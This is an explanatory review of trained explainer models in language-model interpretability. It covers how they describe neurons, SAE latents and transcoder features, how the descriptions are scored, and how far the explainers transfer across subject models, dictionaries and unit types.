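# How trained explainer models generalize across subject models, layers and unit types

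## What explainer models describe, and what it means for one to transfer

An explainer model is a language model that describes, in ordinary words, what some internal part of another language model responds to. It might label one part "city names" and another "phrases indicating due dates". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, use explainer models because these networks have too many parts for people to label by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed a human expert at about 3.6 minutes per neuron. The model they studied, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 458,752 neurons, so labeling them all would take that expert about 27,500 hours.

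Training an explainer takes labeled examples and computing time. Researchers could save much of both if an explainer trained on one kind of model part also worked on another kind, or on another model. They call this transfer, though they use the word for several different things. The *subject model* is the model under study, a *unit* is whatever part of it the explainer describes, and the *backbone* is the pretrained model that researchers fine-tune (train further on a narrower task) to make the explainer.

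### The units

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at layer $l$ as

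$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)}), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. Both blocks only ever add to the running vector. This vector is the *residual stream*, and every block reads from it and writes to it.

The simplest unit is a **raw activation**, the residual stream vector at one layer and one token of one text. It has no activation function, because it is not a detector that fires on some texts and not others. An explainer for raw activations has to report what information that one vector holds. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers of this kind, which answer free-form questions, for example whether the text behind the vector has a positive sentiment. They also gave the explainers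 differences between two activations, such as those from a model before and after fine-tuning.

An **MLP neuron** is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP block, and its activation is the value of that coordinate. Recent models use gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ takes two weighted sums of the block's input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}x, \quad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}x.$$

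Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and roughly equals its input for large positive ones. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs can go with different texts, so Choi and colleagues wrote two descriptions per neuron. For example, one Llama neuron is strongly positive on mentions of the east and strongly negative on mentions of the Pacific Northwest.

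A neuron's activation is a single number, so a vector that represents the neuron has to come from the weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that a strongly active gated neuron responds mainly to one input direction, which is $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ when $u_i$ is positive and $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ when it is negative. The neuron adds a third vector, $W_{\text{down}}^{(i)}$, to the residual stream, with its sign flipped for negative activations.

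Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, and no short description fits them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*,

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

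The list $z$ is far longer than $h$, and almost all of its entries are zero. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 entries were active at a time. An **SAE latent** is one entry of the dictionary. The activation of latent $i$ is $z_i$, and its *decoder direction* is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction.

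A **transcoder feature** is defined by the same two equations, but with a different training target. The transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, under the loss $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, whose second term keeps most features at zero. Its encoder vectors are therefore in the space of the MLP's input and its decoder vectors in the space of the MLP's output, whereas both of an SAE latent's vectors belong to the same activation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer variant that predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLP blocks, so one feature writes to many layers.

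Neurons and transcoder features are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations in the 1B model, and 37.1% and 82.8% in the 27B model.

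### From prompting GPT-4 to training explainers

This line of work began with a method that didn't train an explainer. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability* that the team ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received these as lists of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description. In a second prompt, the team gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token of a test text. They scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activations. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just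 over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the average score was about 0.15. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

Researchers moved away from the earlier methods partly because of their cost. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with them would cost about 200,000 dollars. Most of that cost comes from simulation, which used about 24,000 prompt tokens to score five excerpts. Choi and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce, found simulation too slow to run over every Llama neuron and fine-tuned small models for both describing and simulating neurons.

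The other reason applies to explainers that receive vectors instead of text. A pretrained model has not been trained to describe another network's internals, and it does so badly. When Meng and colleagues fed SAE decoder directions to Gemma 3 27B without fine-tuning, a judge model accepted 1.6% of the resulting descriptions on their main test set. After they fine-tuned Gemma on 1,500 examples, the judge accepted 36.4%. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attributes the weakness of untrained methods to their failure to align the subject's activation space with the model that interprets it and to train that model to extract the information in the activations.

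### Text exemplars and injected vectors

An explainer needs some representation of the unit, and there are two kinds in use.

*Text exemplars* are excerpts on which the unit is strongly active, with the active tokens marked. For example, EleutherAI's prompts put double angle brackets around "over the moon" in one sentence and "till the cows come home" in another, and the explainer has to infer that the latent responds to idioms. Finding the excerpts requires running the subject over a large corpus. Paulo and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and showed their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Because exemplars are plain text, their format doesn't depend on the width of the subject's residual stream or on whether the unit is a neuron or a latent, so the same explainer can at least accept exemplars from any subject.

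*Injection* skips the corpus and gives the explainer a vector. Karvonen and colleagues write a prompt with a placeholder token in it, run the explainer's first layers, and then change the explainer's own residual stream $h$ at the placeholder to

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the vector from the subject. The rescaling means that only the direction of $v$ matters and its length drops out. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, insert the vector one step earlier, among the explainer's input embeddings.

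Vector input ties an explainer to its subject model in a way that text does not. The vector must have the right number of entries, and each direction must represent the same concept as it did in the explainer's training. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the instruction-tuned versions of its subject models as backbones because their hidden sizes match. Equal width is necessary but not sufficient, since two separately trained models may represent the same concept along different directions.

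It also requires choosing which vector to inject. An SAE latent's decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, while the descriptions used to train explainers mostly describe the texts that activate the latent. Meng and colleagues' explainer has to learn how decoder directions map to these descriptions. The choice of vector is much less obvious for neurons and transcoder features, whose input and output vectors are in different places.

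### The scores

The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between a unit's real activations $a_t$ and the activations $s_t$ that a simulator model predicts from the description:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

Take an invented neuron, the five tokens of "Rent is due on Friday", and two candidate descriptions.

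| | Rent | is | due | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Predicted from "due dates" | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The real activations and the first set of predictions both average 3. Their deviations from the mean are (−3, −3, 5, −1, 2) and (−3, −2, 3, −2, 4). The products of the paired deviations sum to 40, and the squares sum to 48 and 42, so $r = 40/\sqrt{48 \times 42} \approx 0.89$. For "days of the week" the same arithmetic gives only $20/\sqrt{48 \times 80} \approx 0.32$, because the simulator got Friday right but missed the token with the strongest activation. Doubling every prediction would change neither figure, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. In practice researchers pool many excerpts. Choi and colleagues used 20 strongly activating excerpts and 5 random ones for each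 sign of each neuron, and the random ones penalize descriptions that are too broad.

Li and colleagues use a *judge score*, in which a language model rates how closely a generated description matches a reference description, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Meng and colleagues use *reference agreement*, the percentage of test latents for which a judge model decides that the generated and reference descriptions agree.

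Both of these need a reference. For SAE latents, the references usually come from Neuronpedia, a public site of mostly machine-written descriptions, so agreement does not guarantee correctness. Raw activations have no such catalog. Li and colleagues get around this by defining the activation of any direction $v$ on any token as its inner product $\langle h, v \rangle$ with the residual stream $h$ at that token, which lets them compute a simulation score. Karvonen and colleagues instead ask questions with known answers. Percentages are not comparable across these papers.

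### Three meanings of transfer

**Direct reuse** means applying a trained explainer to a new target without further training. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained an explainer on one model's activations and then used it on fine-tuned copies of that model. Meng and colleagues also reused their explainer directly, on latents from a second SAE trained separately on the same layer of the same model.

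With **adapter training**, the explainer stays frozen and researchers train only a small map from the new subject's activation space into the space the explainer already reads. Meng and colleagues fit such a map on ordinary text run through both models, so they needed no descriptions of the new subject's latents. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a version called adapter-only transfer, which keeps the backbone and its LoRA fixed. The LoRA is the small set of added weights that holds what the explainer learned in fine-tuning.

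**Retraining** means repeating the whole training recipe on the new target with new examples, reusing none of the learned weights. Karvonen and colleagues report success on Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Claude models, but they trained a separate explainer for each, so their result is evidence that the recipe works across models and doesn't show how well any single explainer transfers.

### A different backbone is not a different subject

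An explainer's backbone can differ from its subject without any transfer taking place. Li and colleagues trained explainers from five backbones, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, all on the latents of one subject, Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen explainer's judge score was within six points of the score for the explainer built from the subject itself. This shows that a Qwen backbone can learn to describe Llama-3.1-8B's latents when trained on them. People often read such results as evidence that explainers carry over between models, but testing whether an explainer trained on one subject works on another requires changing the subject after training.

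| Experiment | Backbone | Subject in training | Subject in use | Training for the new subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No new subject |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Fine-tuned copies of it | None |
| Meng and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B and 4B | Adapter |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter |

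The last row shows why the two questions need separate columns. Although the backbone and the subject in use are both Qwen3-4B, the explainer learned its task on Llama's activations, and only the adapter was trained on Qwen's. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses "self-decoding" and "cross-decoding" for the pairing of subject and backbone, and "full" and "adapter-only" for what was trained. A cross-decoding result may therefore come from an explainer trained in full on the subject it describes.

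## Explainers that read text examples

Work on trained explainers for language models largely begins with an explainer that Transluce released in October 2024. Choi and colleagues built it to describe the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reads only text examples and receives no vectors from inside Llama.

### How Transluce built it

Choi and colleagues first collected exemplars from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million chatbot conversations, and from 10 billion tokens of web text. They cut the chats to 95 tokens and the web texts to 65, and put the 30-token opening of a Llama chat before each web text so that Llama would process it as a user's message. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts on which its activation peaked highest and a second set on which it fell lowest.

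The earlier GPT-4 method gave the explainer a number for every token. Choi and colleagues suspected that this broke up the text too much, so they instead put double curly braces around tokens whose activation was above a cutoff. They set the cutoff as a quantile and adjusted it so that every prompt had at least three marked tokens. GPT-4o-mini, their first explainer, wrote higher-scoring descriptions from the braces than from the numbers.

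A single description was often poor, so they used best-of-$k$ sampling, which generates $k$ descriptions and keeps the best. They varied the exemplars (10 to 20 per prompt) and the worked example each time. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, five samples scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", while the worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The average best score followed a power law in $k$, rising quickly over the first few samples and slowly after that.

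Choosing the best of 50 descriptions means scoring all 50, and a prompted simulator was too slow for that. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and an excerpt and predict an integer from 0 to 10 at each token. They wanted to train the simulator on accurate descriptions but needed a simulator to find them. So they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions of 2,109 neurons, used it to pick the best descriptions of another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

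The last step was distillation, which here means training a model to write in one attempt what best-of-$k$ sampling finds in many. Choi and colleagues did this twice:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the winners. The original model needed about 150 samples to match what the fine-tuned one achieved with 50.
2. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini then described every MLP neuron in Llama, with 25 samples per sign. They took the winning descriptions of 8,000 neurons and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them.

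The Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini explainer it learned from. The team still used the GPT-4o-mini descriptions in the public database because it could produce them faster. The whole database cost about $21,000.

On 100 random neurons, descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini explainer with 25 samples had an average simulation score of 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert. The expert, one of the paper's authors, wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could use the simulator's score to revise them. The simulator may have favored the automated descriptions because it had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer. Choi and colleagues checked this by using a prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, and the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but changing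 the simulator lowered both averages by more than 0.2, far more than the difference between them.

### Why the format could accept any unit

Choi and colleagues define a feature as any function from a model's representation to the real numbers. That covers neurons, SAE latents, transcoder features and arbitrary directions in activation space. Write $\phi_t(d)$ for a unit's activation at token $t$ of excerpt $d$. The explainer's input depends on the unit only through the choice of excerpts and the choice of marked tokens:

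$$E = \text{the } m \text{ excerpts with the largest } \max_t \phi_t(d), \qquad H = \{(d,t) : d \in E,\ \phi_t(d) > \tau\}.$$

Since $\tau$ is a quantile, any strictly increasing transformation of $\phi$ leaves both $E$ and $H$ unchanged. The explainer also gets no information about the unit's layer or weights. If a neuron and a transcoder feature rank all tokens in the same order, the explainer therefore gets the same prompt for both.

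Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. An explainer trained on neurons should therefore describe those features about as well as it describes the neurons themselves. Units that activate on text in patterns neurons rarely produce are harder for it to describe.

### What still ties it to Llama's neurons

The highlighting cutoff and the split by sign both depend on the type of unit. A neuron has some nonzero activation on nearly every token, whereas an SAE latent is exactly zero on most of them, so the same quantile cutoff can mark many tokens for one and almost none for the other. Latents and transcoder features usually cannot be negative, so they need only one set of exemplars, but a direction in the residual stream, like a neuron, can be positive or negative and needs two. This difference in sign seems easy to handle because the explainer already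 receives each sign as a separate prompt.

Sampling only the top activations is a more serious limitation. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on a particular output often had activations below the range their descriptions cover. Texts with weaker activations are usually more varied, and an explainer trained only on the top texts has not been trained to describe them. A raw activation has no top excerpts until someone ranks texts by their inner product with it.

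Other choices depend on the subject model. Every activation in the training data came from text that followed the 30-token chat opening, which contains Llama's knowledge cutoff and a date in July 2024. A base model has no such opening, and other chat models have different ones.

Tokenizers differ too. The braces go around Llama's tokens, which can be pieces of words, and for some characters a single token doesn't decode to readable text. Because the simulator used the same tokenizer as its subject, it could not at first score descriptions that mentioned special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a text or the end of a turn. Choi and colleagues added four tokens to the simulator's vocabulary as stand-ins and included 109 neurons with such descriptions in its training data.

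The explainer has also learned a style of label. It was trained on the descriptions that scored best under one simulator, typically phrases such as "mentions of" or "the token" followed by examples in quotation marks. These describe the texts that activate a neuron but not the neuron's effect on the model's output. If a new unit's reference labels follow a different convention, the explainer may score lower because of its wording, even when it has found the right pattern.

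### Attempts to reuse it

Choi and colleagues suggest that others could apply the pipeline to SAE latents, but they don't report testing this. A proper test would run the Llama explainer, unchanged, on SAE latents or transcoder features and compare its scores with those on neurons. Nobody seems to have published this test or one on a different subject model, though some later work comes close.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, reused the released explainer and simulator without retraining, on a signal that neither had met before. They wanted to describe clusters of Llama neurons that work together on a task. Instead of marking the tokens on which a neuron fires, they marked the earlier tokens that caused it to fire, using the input attribution

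$$x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial x^{(i)}},$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $m$ is the neuron's activation. Like an activation, this is one number per token, so it fits the same format.

The test covered eight hand-picked clusters from the circuit that answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". The best of 20 descriptions from the explainer averaged 0.774, and a human expert's averaged 0.779. The explainer scored higher on four clusters and lower on the other four. Its clearest loss, 0.437 against 0.665, was on a cluster that makes the model output "Austin". This is decent evidence that the explainer can interpret marks that don't represent activations, but the test was small and used the original subject model, and picking the best of 20 by score favors the explainer.

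The labels that Arora and colleagues list for a larger run are less encouraging. Many still contain the curly braces used as markup. One begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader", and another relates "Rapids", from the city of Cedar Rapids, to New York. This may be partly because the excerpts in this run were nearly identical questions about state capitals, whereas the explainer had trained on varied web and chat excerpts. The best cutoff also changed. Arora and colleagues got their highest scores by requiring only one marked string, whereas the explainer had trained on prompts with at least three marked tokens. The cutoff is easy to retune, but researchers who reuse an explainer with its original settings can underestimate it.

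When Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, they switched to a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 because no fine-tuned explainer and simulator existed for Qwen's tokenizer. The simulator predicts one number per token, so its tokens must line up with the subject model's. The explainer depends less on the tokenizer, because it could read Qwen's excerpts as ordinary text with braces in slightly different places. The switch therefore doesn't show that the explainer would have failed on Qwen.

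Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, applied the pipeline to sparse units. They trained an encoder that compresses Llama's activations into a few active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and compared it with SAEs trained on the same text. For each dictionary, they picked 400 concepts at random, generated descriptions from each concept's top-activating exemplars, and scored the descriptions with a fine-tuned simulator. Scores for their encoder's concepts rose with more training data until they plateaued, and concepts that had stopped activating tended to score lower. So the pipeline gives sensible results on units other than neurons. But the study compares dictionaries with each other, and it doesn't show whether the pipeline works better or worse on their concepts than on neurons.

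Other researchers have reused the descriptions instead of the explainer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), for example, uses them as its strongest activation-based baseline for the same Llama neurons.

### Retraining the simulator for SAE latents

Li and colleagues trained a new simulator for SAE latents. They followed Choi and colleagues' procedure but used SAE labels from Neuronpedia and excerpts of web text. Transluce's model card lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, the same as for the neuron simulator, so the main change was in the training data. Training a new simulator suggests that Li and colleagues expected a mismatch between the neuron simulator and SAE latents, but they did not report how the neuron simulator would have scored on latents, so the size of any mismatch is unknown.

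A simulator fine-tuned on neurons will probably be less accurate on latents, because it learns how a typical unit's activations are spread over a text, and a latent's are far sparser than a neuron's. Choi and colleagues also warn that their simulator may have learned patterns between descriptions and activations that mean nothing to a person. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, says more generally that a high score may reflect the simulator's own pattern-matching more than the quality of the description.

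This makes scores hard to compare across unit types. With the new simulator, Neuronpedia's own labels for held-out latents averaged 0.43, lower than the 0.61 for neurons. But the simulator, the excerpts and the units all differ, so we can't conclude that the latents had worse descriptions.

Simulation scoring can also miss overly broad descriptions, an error that seems especially likely when an explainer moves from neurons to latents. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the description "the word stop" can predict activation on every "stop" and still reach a high correlation. An explainer trained on neurons, which have looser patterns, could write many such descriptions without lowering its score much.

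### A controlled test from computer vision

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) tested an explainer on networks it was not trained on, but with image models. The explainer, MILAN, reads the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked. For its training data, people wrote three descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, so MILAN could be trained on some networks and tested on others. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how close a generated description is in meaning to the human ones.

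| Neurons described | Trained on other neurons of the same network | Trained on different networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, a classifier | 0.35 and 0.28 | 0.28 (from AlexNet) |
| AlexNet, a classifier | 0.39 and 0.47 | 0.35 (from ResNet152) |
| BigGAN, an image generator | 0.49 and 0.52 | 0.34 (from classifiers) |
| A vision transformer | Not reported | 0.34 (from convolutional networks) |

The paired scores are for versions of a network trained on two image collections, ImageNet and Places. Moving between the two classifiers lowered the score by a small to moderate amount, and moving from classifiers to a generator lowered it by about a third. MILAN tended to fail on unfamiliar content. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, used vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the marked region.

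*DeViL* (2023), a later trained explainer, improved only slightly on MILAN in the same tests. For example, when trained on classifiers and tested on BigGAN, it scored about 0.36, compared with 0.34 for MILAN. *CoSy* (2024) says MILAN's dependence on its labeled dataset limits its use for other tasks.

So marked examples let an explainer work on a new architecture, but it can still fail on content that is new to it. An explainer built on Llama may well handle such content better, because Llama starts with far broader knowledge than MILAN's small captioning model had. The odd labels in *ADAG* are a reason not to assume this.

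### What prompted explainers suggest

A prompted explainer has not been trained on any unit type, so it has no training to transfer between types. Its results can still show whether a unit type's exemplars contain a pattern that a reader could find. Paulo and colleagues found SAE latents much easier to interpret than neurons with their prompted pipeline, even when they counted only the most active neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues themselves read the top excerpts for 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE latents from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They did this without knowing which units were which, and found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

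Both results suggest that latents and transcoder features would be no harder than neurons for an explainer that reads exemplars. They can't show whether training the explainer on neurons would help or hurt its performance on these units. Changing the subject model may matter more than changing the unit type. OpenAI reported that its prompted method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

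There is less reason to run the missing tests now than in 2024, because prompted models have improved so much. *SAEExplainer* compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, with labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measured how often a text written from the label activated the latent. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 21% for the default labels and 40% for Claude's. *SAEExplainer* divides current methods for explaining SAE latents into prompted models that read texts and trained models that read vectors, which leaves out trained models that read texts, like Transluce's.

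## Explainers that read internal vectors, and their transfer to unseen latents and dictionaries

An explainer that reads vectors gets the same prompt for every unit except for the injected vector. Its success on new units therefore depends on how well it reads directions that were not in its training data.

### Reading vectors without training

The approach grew out of a method that required no training. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) prompted Llama-2-70B-Chat to summarize a message, but put five placeholder tokens where the message would have been. At the third layer, they overwrote the residual stream at those tokens with a vector from any layer of the same model's run on another text. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, they expected the layers to share one representation, which would let an early layer read a vector from a late one.

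They tested this on text-based games. Given the vector at the last mention of an object, the model had to choose between two possible states of that object. It recovered 60% to 80% of this information, about as much as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples.

Some of what the model wrote did not come from the vector. If a vector holds only "Mount Everest", a fluent model may add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each word's probability with and without the vector and highlighted the words that the vector made more likely.

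In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SAE latents. They asked the model "What does X mean?" and replaced the residual stream at X with the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a scale. The answers are sensitive to that scale, which makes the untrained method awkward to use on many latents.

### How a trained explainer receives the vector

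Li and colleagues insert the vector at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors. For example, the prompt may be "What does X mean at layer 12?", with the latent's direction in place of the embedding of X. They then fine-tune the explainer to write the latent's Neuronpedia label. For a label with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and a latent with direction $v$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, \text{prompt}, v),$$

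averaged over the training latents. This is the usual next-token loss, except that it counts only the tokens of the label.

It isn't obvious why a model could read a vector from layer 20 when it is inserted where a word's embedding normally goes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also insert vectors at the embedding layer, scaled to be much longer than ordinary token embeddings. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process it.

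Meng and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the vector at the layer that the SAE describes. At each of the last four tokens of the prompt, they change the residual stream $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of $h$ over those four tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the average length is 500, the explainer receives the latent's direction with a length of 100, however long $v$ was. The explainer then completes the phrase "The target concept is:" in at most 15 tokens. The loss is the same as above.

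They freeze every layer up to the injection point and train only the layers above it, the final normalization and the output layer. In their main experiments, the backbone is the subject model itself, so adding $v$ to its residual stream has roughly the same effect as the latent firing in the subject. The upper layers can therefore process that direction before any training, but they have to learn how to name it.

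Injection strength matters little above a minimum. With $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.0, reference agreement on the main test set stayed between 50.6% and 53.6%, but at 0.01 it fell to 18.9%. Meng and colleagues trained a new explainer for each strength, so the result shows that the training recipe is robust to this choice, but leaves open whether a trained explainer would tolerate a change in strength.

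*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) keeps the whole language model frozen and trains only a small map that transforms the vector before injection, again with a loss on the label tokens.

These explainers are given no text that activates the latent, no activation values and no encoder weights. The encoder determines when a latent fires, so two latents with similar decoder directions but different encoder weights would fire on different texts and still get nearly the same description. An explainer can therefore do well only if decoder directions predict well which texts activate latents.

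The input also doesn't identify the dictionary. A latent from another SAE on the same layer is a direction in the same space, so the explainer can be reused directly on a new dictionary.

### Unseen latents from the training dictionary

The easiest transfer is to held-out latents from the dictionary the explainer was trained on. Li and colleagues used SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection with about 131,000 latents for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They held out 50 latents per layer, 1,550 in all, and compared the trained explainer with two simpler methods. Nearest-neighbor lookup finds the training latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the new one and copies its label. Untrained reading runs SelfIE at five scales and keeps the best of the five descriptions. The table gives both scores multiplied by 100.

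| Method | Judge score | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Nearest-neighbor lookup | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained reading, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 |

The lookup score is the most useful comparison. Large dictionaries contain many similar latents, so a held-out latent can be new to the explainer and still closely resemble one in its training data. Copying a neighbor's label scores 58.5 without reading the direction. The explainer's lead of almost 18 points is therefore better evidence of generalization than its score of 76.2 alone.

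Of the two simpler methods, lookup scores higher with the judge, while untrained reading scores slightly higher with the simulator. Lookup always returns a real Neuronpedia label, written in the style of the reference, which may help it with the judge.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and told it to pick the top rating when unsure between the top two. To check the judge's ratings, a person compared 100 pairs of descriptions. The person and the judge had the same preference in 64 pairs and opposite preferences in 3. In most of the rest, one of them rated the pair a tie.

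The researchers also read 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and attributed only about 27% of the zeros to explainer errors. Faulty or vague Neuronpedia labels accounted for 43.5%. For example, one latent fires on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer wrote that it marks comparisons or contrasts, but its Neuronpedia label mentions "computational or algorithmic processes". The rest were judge errors or latents that fire too rarely to characterize. This check could only find scores that were too low, because nobody reread the descriptions that the judge had accepted.

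With 1,024 labeled latents per layer, 0.8% of the full set, the explainer reached a judge score of about 54, which is 71% of its final score. Lookup scores slightly higher than that only when it uses the whole training set.

The scores also depend heavily on the subject and its dictionary. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as both subject and backbone, the trained explainer scored 43.5, lookup 32.4 and untrained reading 24.1. The three methods ranked in the same order as before, but the explainer's lead over lookup shrank to 11 points.

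Meng and colleagues used cleaner labels. They first inspected 200 random latents from one layer of Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the top excerpts had no coherent pattern, and for another 22 the Neuronpedia label was wrong. The remaining 23 (11.5%) had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. They therefore used a Qwen3-30B model to filter the labels, and trained and tested only on latents that passed.

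Their main explainer reads latents from a 262,000-latent SAE at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. On the main test set of 1,000 held-out latents, reference agreement rose from 36.4% with 1,500 labeled pairs to 48.1% with 12,000 and 52.3% with 48,000, a gain of only about 16 percentage points from 32 times as many labels.

A second test set holds 200 latents with low index numbers. The training objective of these SAEs prioritizes low-index latents, which have to reconstruct much of the activation without the rest of the dictionary. The explainer learned these latents fastest, reaching 74.0% agreement after 1,500 pairs and 80.5% after 12,000. More data did not help beyond that point. A few thousand labels may therefore be enough for someone interested mainly in the most prominent latents.

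These percentages apply to latents with clear patterns and good labels, and agreement on a random latent would mean much less. The judge is also lenient, accepting descriptions that are broader or narrower than the reference, or only directly associated with it, so "animals" could pass for "horses". In some disagreements, though, the explainer's description may be better than the label. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the explainer wrote "forever", the word on which the latent fires most strongly in every excerpt.

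### A second dictionary on the same layer

Meng and colleagues then gave the same explainer the decoder directions of a different SAE on layer 16, without further training. This SAE has 65,000 latents, none of which the explainer had trained on. The strict set in the table contains 1,000 latents that passed a tougher version of the filter.

| SAE being described | Main set | Strict set | Low-index set |
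|---|---|---|---|
| 262,000 latents, used in training | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| 65,000 latents, new to the explainer | 64.4% | 65.9% | 56.5% |

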